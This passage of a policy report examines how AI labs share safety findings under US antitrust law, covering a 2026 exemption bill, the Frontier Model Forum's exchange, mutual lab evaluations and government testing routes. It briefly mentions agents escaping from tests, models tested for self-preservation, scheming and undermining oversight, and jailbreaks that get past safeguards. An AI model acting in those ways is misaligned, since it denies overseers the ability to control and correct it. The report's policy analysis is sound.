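In the invented case from the first section, Lab A finds that its own unreleased model and Lab B's public model can both carry out most of an attack on a water utility. The table lists five messages Lab A might send, from lowest to highest legal risk. The ratings are a judgement based on the principles above, because the leading cases deal with prices and output in other industries.

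| Message | Fact or agreement | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This kind of prompt gets past the safeguards on your model." | Fact | Low | It helps Lab B improve its product and contains no commercial plans |
| "Your public model completed most stages of our test attack." | Fact | Low, but higher if Lab A adds its own model's results | Results for an unreleased model show how good a future product will be |
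| "Our safeguard adds a tenth to the cost of each answer." | Fact | High | Lab B could use it to predict Lab A's prices |
| "We plan to release our next model in March." | Fact | High | Lab B learns how long it can wait before it has to compete |
| "Let's both hold our next models until the safeguards work." | Proposed agreement | Very high | If Lab B accepts, the labs have agreed to restrict output |

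Sharing a technical weakness is the easiest disclosure to defend under competition law, because companies in many industries already warn each other about security flaws. The legal risk would rise if the labs then agreed on which safeguards neither would offer.

Lab A can also report the test result with fairly little legal risk if it doesn't mention its own unreleased model. As the first section explained, Lab B doesn't need to know about that model to fix the problem.

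Although costs and release dates are only facts, companies can use them to coordinate. Lab A could describe how its safeguard works and leave Lab B to calculate its own costs. It could give the release date only to a government tester, who needs it. It would be hard to argue that Lab B needed Lab A's costs or release date for its safety work.

The proposal to delay is different because, if Lab B accepts, the two labs have made the kind of agreement Section 1 covers. If Lab B doesn't answer but postpones its model anyway, a court might infer that it accepted. Even if Lab B refuses, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can use its own statute to act against Lab A for inviting collusion. Lab A could avoid these risks by delaying its own model, explaining the danger to Lab B and letting Lab B decide what to do. But Lab A might then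 lose customers if Lab B didn't delay, which is why a lab would want an agreement.

### Existing protections and their limits

The American authorities have faced a similar problem before. Lawyers were advising companies not to share information about cyber threats with competitors, so in April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement. They wrote that antitrust was not, and should not be, a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for the bill discussed below, quotes the statement.

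The 2014 statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack, threat signatures and defensive measures. It does not give the same assurance about sharing prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans. Information about a jailbreak or an attempt to steal a model is fairly similar to the technical information covered. A test result showing that a model can help design a biological weapon is less similar, and a lab would have to argue by analogy that the statement applies. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the statement does not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

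The guidance also describes only how two federal agencies intend to use their powers. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state authorities can still sue.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the company's plans. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, these procedures often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. The delay matters less for a permanent arrangement, because labs could describe the categories of information they wanted to exchange, wait for one answer and rely on it afterwards. The Electric Power Research Institute obtained a business review letter in 2000 for a programme to exchange cybersecurity information in the energy industry.

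The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps companies that form joint research or production ventures. Courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the government, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple that amount. However, the notification procedure requires a written agreement, and Just Security argues that formal contracts seldom suit fast-moving security work. The Act would suit a planned programme of joint testing better. Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial for agreements between labs to slow down.

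Companies also had general guidance until December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The guidelines did not mention AI and could not make an illegal exchange legal, so withdrawing them did not change the law. But a lab's lawyers can no longer cite them when approving an exchange. The agencies have been reviewing the subject since early 2026 and have asked for public comments. Several organisations, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, urged them to cover AI security.

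Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes give labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

### The July 2026 bill, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (D) and Jim Banks (R) and Representatives Bob Latta (R) and George Whitesides (D) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914). The bill would exempt specified conduct between competitors from antitrust law. The exemption would cover both exchanging facts and agreeing to slow down, with different conditions for each.

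The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* begins with definitions. A covered risk is the potential for one of six things to happen:

- A "covered nation", meaning China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity it controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
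- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant effect on security or public health and safety.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or greatly helps other AI to improve, and so creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of these harms or acting for a covered nation.

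This list covers most capabilities of concern and the agents that escaped from tests in 2026. Because it includes potential harm, labs would not have to wait for an incident. It leaves out less serious weaknesses, such as a jailbreak that only makes a model swear.

The permitted purposes are protecting against, identifying, evaluating, testing, analysing, preventing, investigating or reducing a covered risk. A security purpose must be the "exclusive" purpose, which the bill defines as leaving no more than an insubstantial part of the action for anything else. This could be a difficult test, because a lab that has fallen behind its rivals gains commercially from almost any delay, even if it sincerely believes the delay is necessary.

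Section 3 would let companies exchange information about a covered risk, or help each other with software, hardware, data or staff, without telling the government. They could also coordinate or make agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. For a delay, they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill has no waiting period, so they could presumably start as soon as they had sent the notice.

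The public would not see the notice. The bill exempts it from freedom of information requests and lets the department use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. Secrecy makes sense for details of a dangerous capability, but customers might then not know why several labs had postponed their models at once.

A lab that receives information would have to use it for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls to stop employees using it for anything else. This might mean keeping a rival's test results within the safety team and away from product planners.

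The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a lab can still be sued and would have to prove that it qualifies. It must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the exemption allows. The exemption would therefore improve a lab's chances in court but might not spare it the cost of a lawsuit.

The bill also lists conduct that remains illegal: price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, presents most of this list as a general limit. The bill applies the list only to exchanges of information and assistance, not to agreements on delay. The summary also states that companies must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, but the bill requires this only for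 a delay or other restriction.

Under section 4, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a collaboration that violates the antitrust laws if its members could not prove they qualified for the exemption. Even if they qualified, the court could stop it if the Attorney General showed that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. That might happen, for example, if a group of labs delayed a model that defenders needed to find flaws in their own systems.

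For Lab A, the bill would make the first two messages legally safer to send if they concerned a covered risk. It would not protect the message about costs. It might protect the release date if the lab could show that it shared the date only for security reasons, and it would protect the agreement to delay if the labs gave notice and met the other conditions. The bill would therefore change the law most for agreements to slow down, at the bottom of the table, rather than for the technical warnings that most people mean by sharing findings. It would change only American law, so authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where the labs also sell their models, could still apply their own rules.

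### How the June amendment differed

Latta had already proposed similar text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has the same burden of proof and nearly the same list of risks, but it would give the government more control.

| | Amendment, June | Bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| What labs could do about a delay | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate strategies | Coordinate and make agreements |
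| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who could seek an injunction | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| How the government could overcome the exemption | By determining that the companies lacked good faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | By showing a court that the conduct would probably increase the overall risk |

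The most important difference is that the July bill protects an agreement to delay as well as the exchange of information that leads up to it, while the amendment expressly protects only the exchange. Labs could have argued that the amendment implicitly protected the agreement too, since it required notice of the "proposed coordinated delay", but relying on that argument would have been risky.

The amendment also gives much more weight to the agencies' opinion. If either agency determined that a collaboration was unreasonably anticompetitive, the labs would lose their immunity, so a lab's lawyers would find it hard to rely on. The July bill gives labs more certainty but provides weaker supervision. It also leaves out the FTC, whose chair became one of the exemption's main critics.

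### What had happened by December 2026

The exemption was not law in early December 2026, and it was unclear whether the final defence bill would contain it.

The House passed its version of the defence bill, but it is also unclear whether that version included Latta's amendment. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 15 September an unnamed source told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, that lawmakers had added the Banks and Schiff proposal to the defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year. An exemption in an early draft may not reach the final law, because negotiators from the two chambers rewrite the bill.

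They were still doing so in December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the finished package might appear within days and that leaders had agreed to include new controls on chip sales to China. If the package omits the antitrust exemption, the separate bill will expire with the current Congress in January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill could still pass, since it has sponsors in both parties and Whitesides is a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety.

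The Justice Department had apparently not issued new guidance either by early December. Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, said in September that it was considering some. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still calling for guidance in mid-November.

### The dispute over a waiver

The argument became public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said that officials would not have to take part. One of his ideas was shared checkpoints. If a model showed a certain level of hacking ability, for instance, its developer would have to pass agreed safety tests before going further. A lab that adopted such a rule alone might fall behind, which is a reason for labs to agree on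 one together.

But a checkpoint goes beyond discussion because it is a promise to limit development, and Amodei himself acknowledged that some forms of coordination on pace were legally difficult. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described AI companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI took the opposite view of the law. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said on 15 September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the work to cooperation between airlines. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation.

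Three days after Lehane's remarks, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down when other executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country. Public approval of an essay is not obviously a binding agreement, and the companies may well win. Still, the case shows that private plaintiffs can sue a lab whatever the agencies think. Their complaint is about the alleged slowdown, so the case does not show that exchanging findings is legally risky.

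Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, suspected the labs of trying to protect themselves from competition. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away. He argued that new regulations would make it harder for small companies to enter the market, while an exemption would let the existing leaders coordinate. He was giving his personal opinion, not FTC policy, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

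Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor of the labs, similarly objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the labs' request "a ruse".

Supporters of the bill reply that its protection would be available to developers of any size, and that small companies need it most because they can't afford lengthy legal reviews. This is a fair answer for exchanges of facts, since a startup loses little when larger labs warn each other about a jailbreak, particularly if it can receive the warning too. It is a weaker answer to the worry about delays. If the leading labs agreed on a checkpoint that required expensive tests, customers and governments might come to expect the same tests from everyone, including companies that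 had no say in designing them. This concern may still be valid even though Gomez has a commercial interest in raising it.

Several current and former enforcers thought the existing law was good enough. Woodward said that any frontier lab with a specific concern "would get a meeting" at the Justice Department. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that the law already permits genuine collaboration on safety and security, and that companies can make safe products without coordinating. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products and that AI was not exempt from them.

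They are probably right about technical warnings. But Woodward can speak only for his own department, and a sympathetic meeting there won't prevent a private lawsuit. Kanter's point about safe products also applies better to a flaw that one lab can fix than to a race in which each lab fears being the only one to wait.

The best evidence on the supporters' side comes from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. He testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security adds that employees of leading labs often cite their lawyers' fears in private. The article is not neutral, since it was written by people who had developed their own proposal and advised the sponsors' offices, but Meserole's account is specific.

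Distillation is a harder case than most because labs that jointly decided to block a suspected distiller's accounts might be accused of a boycott, which is more serious than exchanging facts about those accounts. The July bill's protection for information and assistance does not permit boycotts, so the labs might still need legal advice about the problem that the bill's sponsors emphasise most.

The bill also has support from outside the industry. Gail Slater, another former head of the Antitrust Division, said in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that exchanges between rivals can harm competition but that the exemption was well designed to limit the danger. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, they "lose the excuse for staying silent". His argument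 is a good one even if antitrust law was never the main obstacle.

Most of the Chamber of Commerce's anonymous experts opposed a statutory exemption but wanted guidance, perhaps through business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that agencies should not try to balance lost competition against greater safety, partly because of the engineers' case. That expert preferred guidance because the agencies could easily change or withdraw it. But like the 2014 statement, guidance that is easy to withdraw gives a lab less certainty and can't bind private plaintiffs.

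### Whether labs "cannot legally" share findings

Labs can generally share findings with each other legally. No rule of American competition law forbids a lab to tell a rival that its safeguards have failed or that its model can help with an attack. The Forum's members have signed an agreement to exchange such information, and enforcers from both parties have said that the law allows genuine cooperation on safety. Sharing release plans and costs is much more likely to be illegal, and an agreement to slow down probably would be.

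Labs can share most findings, but they can't be completely sure how a court would view every exchange. That uncertainty can discourage sharing, because a researcher who has to consult a lawyer before contacting another lab may decide not to bother, and the lawyer has little to gain from saying yes. Clear guidance on sharing technical weaknesses and test results would remove much of this problem without allowing labs to coordinate their releases.

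It would not remove the other reasons for silence. Just Security itself accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. When Google and OpenAI explained their delays in 2026, neither blamed antitrust law. A lab that says it legally can't share a finding should therefore be able to explain which part of the message creates the problem and why it can't leave that part out.

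## How labs exchange findings with each other

Labs share findings with each other mainly through an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. It sets rules for sharing findings but lets each company decide whether to share any. Labs have also tested each other's models with each other's consent, and in December 2026 several acted together after private briefings about a threat to encryption.

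### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to determine what the members could share and what legal protection they needed. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) calls the result a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" and confirms that all six members have joined it. The agreement is separate from membership, so the Forum could presumably let non-member companies sign it.

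A finding qualifies only if it concerns a vulnerability, a threat or a capability of concern, the three categories described in the first section. The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the list short. It argues in its brief that a narrow scope connects teams working on the same problem at different companies and gives them information they can use. In a broader exchange, labs could miss an important warning among reports of ordinary faults, such as a chatbot that invents quotations.

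The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a finding. The brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. In the invented case from the first section, Lab A discovers that Lab B's public model can carry out most stages of an attack on a water utility. The table shows what each use might allow Lab B to do if both labs had signed the agreement and Lab A shared its test.

| Permitted use | What Lab B might do |
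|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of attackers who use this method |
| Safe development of models | Create training examples that teach its model to refuse the dangerous stages |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone uses the model against a utility |
| Model evaluations | Run the test on its next model before release |
| Safeguards | Block the inputs that Lab A used |
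| Safety research | Study why its existing safeguards missed the problem |
| Safety guidance | Revise its internal rules on which abilities need extra protection |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Look for customers who are already attempting the attack |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own computers for the same weaknesses |

These limits are necessary because a good test of hacking ability is also good practice material. Lab B's engineers could train a model on Lab A's tasks until it completed every stage. Doing so to make a more capable product would break the rules, but Lab A would have trouble proving it, since Lab B's next model might hack better simply because it was a better model overall.

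The Forum's trial notices before the signing covered Anthropic's jailbreaks and OpenAI's misuse reports. Because they drew on published material, they could only show whether the right people received them, not whether rivals would keep a secret.

### Lab A's finding in the Forum's channel

Lab A's finding qualifies, since the Forum gives offensive cyberattacks as an example of a capability of concern. If Lab A also found a way past Lab B's safeguards, that would count as a vulnerability. Lab A would leave out its unreleased model, for the competition-law reasons given in the last section, and send the rest.

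The Frontier Model Forum says that its "legal and technical infrastructure" keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, but it has not explained how in its announcement, progress update or brief. The Forum also leaves open whether Lab A would send the finding to Lab B alone or to all six members, whether Forum staff would read it first or only run the system that carries it, and whether Lab A could hide its name. Anonymity would reduce the risk of retaliation but make it harder for Lab B to ask questions.

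Lab B's obligations are equally unclear. A software company that receives a private report of a flaw usually expects the finder to publish after a set period, so it has a reason to fix the flaw quickly. The Forum has published no deadline for Lab B to reply, no penalty for ignoring the warning and no way for Lab A to take the matter further. If Lab B did nothing, Lab A might have to go to the government.

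### What the exchange has achieved

The Forum's accounts of its results are positive but give little detail. In February 2026 it reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. In May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but did not name a flaw that a member had fixed.

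The Forum's most specific product from the exchange concerns dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. The Forum wrote guidance on how models should answer such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and assembled datasets for testing the models. This work is useful, but writing guidance together is easier than telling a competitor that its model is dangerous.

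All these claims come from the Forum, which has an interest in the scheme looking successful. Meserole, who heads an existing channel, advised Congress to strengthen such channels before creating new ones, partly because established relationships work faster. His advice is reasonable, but someone in his position would be expected to give it.

The three publications on the Frontier Model Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* do not include the agreement's full text, an outside evaluation or a figure for how much members have shared. The Forum could publish some figures without revealing secrets, such as the number of findings in each category, how many members contributed and how long recipients took to act. Such figures could reveal the free-rider problem described earlier, for instance if one company supplied nearly everything.

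Incidents in the summer of 2026 give outsiders a little more evidence of how well the exchange works. Agents that escape from a test fit the Forum's category of capabilities of concern, which includes model autonomy. Yet Anthropic credited OpenAI's public announcement, not a message through the Forum, with prompting the search that uncovered its own incidents. The exchange may have worked well in other cases, but in the best-documented one it apparently did not alert Anthropic before the public announcement.

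### The exchange on adversarial distillation

The best outside evidence that members use the channel concerns adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its outputs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying, identify who was behind it and try to stop it. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

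The report does not list what the companies exchanged, but the methods of distillation suggest what would help. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several methods, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning on thousands of science problems and then training a second model on the answers. A copier might also ask the model to correct samples of reasoning, or to explain how it grades other models' work. Each request can have an innocent purpose, so a single lab may be unable to tell a copier from a busy researcher. The same pattern at three labs in the same week would be more suspicious, but the labs can only see it if they share what they observe.

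Labs can share findings about distillation more easily than findings about a capability of concern. The culprit is an outsider, so the lab that reports it looks like a victim and doesn't have to admit that its own model did something frightening. The report also reveals little about the lab's next product. Every member stands to gain from sharing, because a copied model can undercut all of them on price. An anonymous source in the Hindustan Times report said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. In terms of the earlier model, the cost of disclosure *c* is low and the benefit *b* is high.

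Blocking copiers protects members' revenue, but the agreement's nine permitted uses are supposed to be for safety and security. The Forum has a serious safety argument, since copies can lack the original model's safeguards. Members can probably satisfy the rules by sharing only what they need to detect the copying. The labs have not shown how much Chinese AI progress has depended on distillation, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the danger is to the public and how much is to the labs' profits.

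Even here, uncertainty about antitrust law limited what the companies shared, according to Hindustan Times' sources. In written testimony two months later, Meserole asked for clearer guidance, which he said would be especially valuable on distillation. The labs are likely to be more hesitant to share a finding that embarrasses one of them than information about a threat they all want to stop.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

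In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other API access to their models and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved without an outside filter blocking the test. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts and schemed against their users.

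Each lab found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more than they should have with simulated requests for help with serious harm, including biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

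Anthropic and OpenAI also published results that favoured each other. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI praised Claude's handling of conflicting instructions. These results make the labs' criticisms easier to believe, because a lab that only wanted to damage its rival would have left them out.

Because both labs had consented, the testers didn't have to worry about breaking a customer contract, and the safeguards did not block their tests. Each lab also knew that the other was about to publish findings on its models, which discouraged exaggeration. But in late July, about a month before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, although it told Wired that OpenAI could still have access for safety evaluations.

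The exercise is weaker evidence about urgent or dangerous findings. It covered models that were already public, and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results appeared. The labs also said they were not aiming for exact comparisons, because each knew its own models much better than the other's. Most importantly, a lab can refuse to take part, so Lab A could not have used this method to warn Lab B about the water utility if Lab B had not agreed to the test.

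In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This differs from mutual testing because the evaluators would not work for a competitor. It might produce better findings, since independent staff can see more than a rival would be allowed to, but it would still require a way to share those findings with the other labs.

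### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 eight technology companies urged organisations to replace their encryption as soon as possible. The companies did so after private briefings on new discoveries made with AI, according to *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something." He singled out RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, two methods that protect much of the world's web traffic and online banking.

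The companies told the public what to do without revealing the discovery. In two sentences, OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* supports government advice to adopt new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It mentions no AI model or mathematical result. Leaving these out makes sense if the discovery could help attackers. Sabin and Olson add that foreign spies would immediately target a working method, which is another reason to brief as few people as possible.

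Nobody has said publicly that the briefings went through the Forum, and the list of companies that signed the statement suggests a different or wider group. Forum members Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Meta, also a member, did not. Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle signed without being members. A wider group would be sensible for this kind of threat, because a warning about encryption has to reach the companies that run the internet's infrastructure, whether or not they build AI models.

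The arrangements seem to have been hasty. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning* reports that some versions of the statement listed SpaceX as a signatory and others did not. Elon Musk said he had been busy and had "missed the request". An exchange with a named contact at each company should not depend on the chief executive's availability.

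Secrecy also left outsiders unsure how worried to be. The US National Security Agency first described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It then joined two other government offices in saying that they did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but not yet practical, but an administrator deciding whether to spend money on new encryption this month would struggle to know which to act on.

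### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to create a standards body for frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

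The companies have confirmed the idea of a joint standards body but not the details. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, and Hassabis has publicly referred to "our proposal". The talks began before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's unnamed sources gave the provisional name, Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the plan to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that The Next Web had not verified these details. There was no sign of a launch by early December, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

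The labs had first wanted federal oversight. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a more detailed account by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, relays The Information's report that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The draft stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

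SAFA's reported tasks mainly involve setting rules. It would support outside testing before release, decide how developers should report safety incidents, define what the labs' voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. None of these tasks would require labs to share their findings with each other. Labs could learn from each other's incident reports if SAFA collected them and circulated the lessons, but the published accounts don't specify who would receive the reports.

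The working group had also not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. If SAFA did, it would soon learn which weaknesses several labs had in common and have to decide whom to tell. Some members wanted more testing than CAISI, the government body, can currently provide.

SAFA could make the Forum's exchange more useful even without exchanging findings itself. If every lab ran the same tests, Lab B would know what Lab A meant by "most stages of the attack" and could compare the result with its own. But a new body can also be a way of appearing to act. One person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

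### Labs outside the exchange

The Forum's six members do not include every company that can build a dangerous model. SpaceX, Cohere and the Chinese labs are outside it, as are many smaller developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If Lab B were outside the Forum, Lab A could not warn it through the agreement as the Forum originally announced it.

The Forum responds that it started with its members as a first step and intends to expand. In February 2026 it announced plans for a pilot with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it still described this expansion as work in progress and gave no names or dates. It also intends to distribute safety tools more widely. These plans partly answer the objection, but small developers seem likely to wait longest.

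Members have an understandable reason to be selective about which labs they admit. Suppose a small lab's findings would be worth 0.2 to each of the six members, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that it leaks something, which would harm each member by 10. The expected loss from a leak is 0.5 per member, so admitting the lab would leave each member worse off by 0.3, or 1.8 in total. But if admitting it would prevent harm worth 3 to its customers and the public, keeping it out is a bad decision for society.

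An easier solution would be for the Forum to warn outside labs about problems with their own models without giving them the rest of what members share. A small lab needs to know that its safeguards have failed, but it can fix them without seeing Google's or Meta's findings. The Forum could do this before it settles the harder question of who should become a full participant.

Open-weight developers especially need to hear about a dangerous capability before they release a model, because they can't change copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its model on its own computers can still add a safeguard after a warning. The agreement doesn't exclude open-weight models as such, since Meta has access and has published several, but that is little help to a small company without the same access.

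Sharing findings with foreign labs also raises a legal problem. Meserole asked for guidance on both antitrust law and export control law, which restricts the transfer of some technology abroad. Sharing with Chinese labs is especially awkward because some of them are suspects in the exchange on distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly copying Claude's abilities. American labs are unlikely to show those companies how they detect copying, but they could still warn them about a dangerous flaw, since a Chinese model could help someone attack a water utility in any country.

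## How findings reach government, and what protects them there

If Lab B ignored the warning about the water utility, Lab A could turn to the US government. By early December 2026 it had three routes, and officials had been planning a fourth. All are voluntary, and each accepts different material.

| Route | What goes in | Who receives it | What they may do with it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
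| CAISI testing agreements (operating) | A model, often with weakened safeguards | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Test the model and advise its developer | Results and suggested repairs |
| Pre-release framework (agreed in August 2026) | A model that is nearly ready for release | Several agencies, with the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models qualify | Assess the model for up to 30 days and help choose its early users | Assessments, where officials think it appropriate |
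| Gold Eagle clearinghouse (launched in July 2026) | Software flaws that AI has found | The Treasury, the Department of War and the federal cybersecurity agency | Check, rank and pass on the flaws | Repair information for software makers and users |
| AI-ISAC (apparently still a plan) | Threats involving AI systems | Undecided | Undecided | Warnings to companies and infrastructure operators |

### CAISI's testing agreements

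The oldest route for sharing findings with government is through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated both and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five companies as every major American frontier lab, although Meta is not among them.

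Labs give the government the model itself, before or after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they tested each other's models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased advanced models.

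Findings made this way reach agencies beyond CAISI. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

In return, the lab gets free testing by people who know things it doesn't. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI can't order a lab to fix anything or postpone a release.

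CAISI would be a good place for Lab A to take its finding, because it can test Lab B's public model without Lab B's permission. But Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so a later administration could close it or change its work. Whoever inherited its files would then have the findings in them.

### The classified benchmark and the pre-release framework

Executive Order 14409 created a separate route in June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark measures hacking, Lab A's result would be relevant to it, unlike a result about biological weapons.

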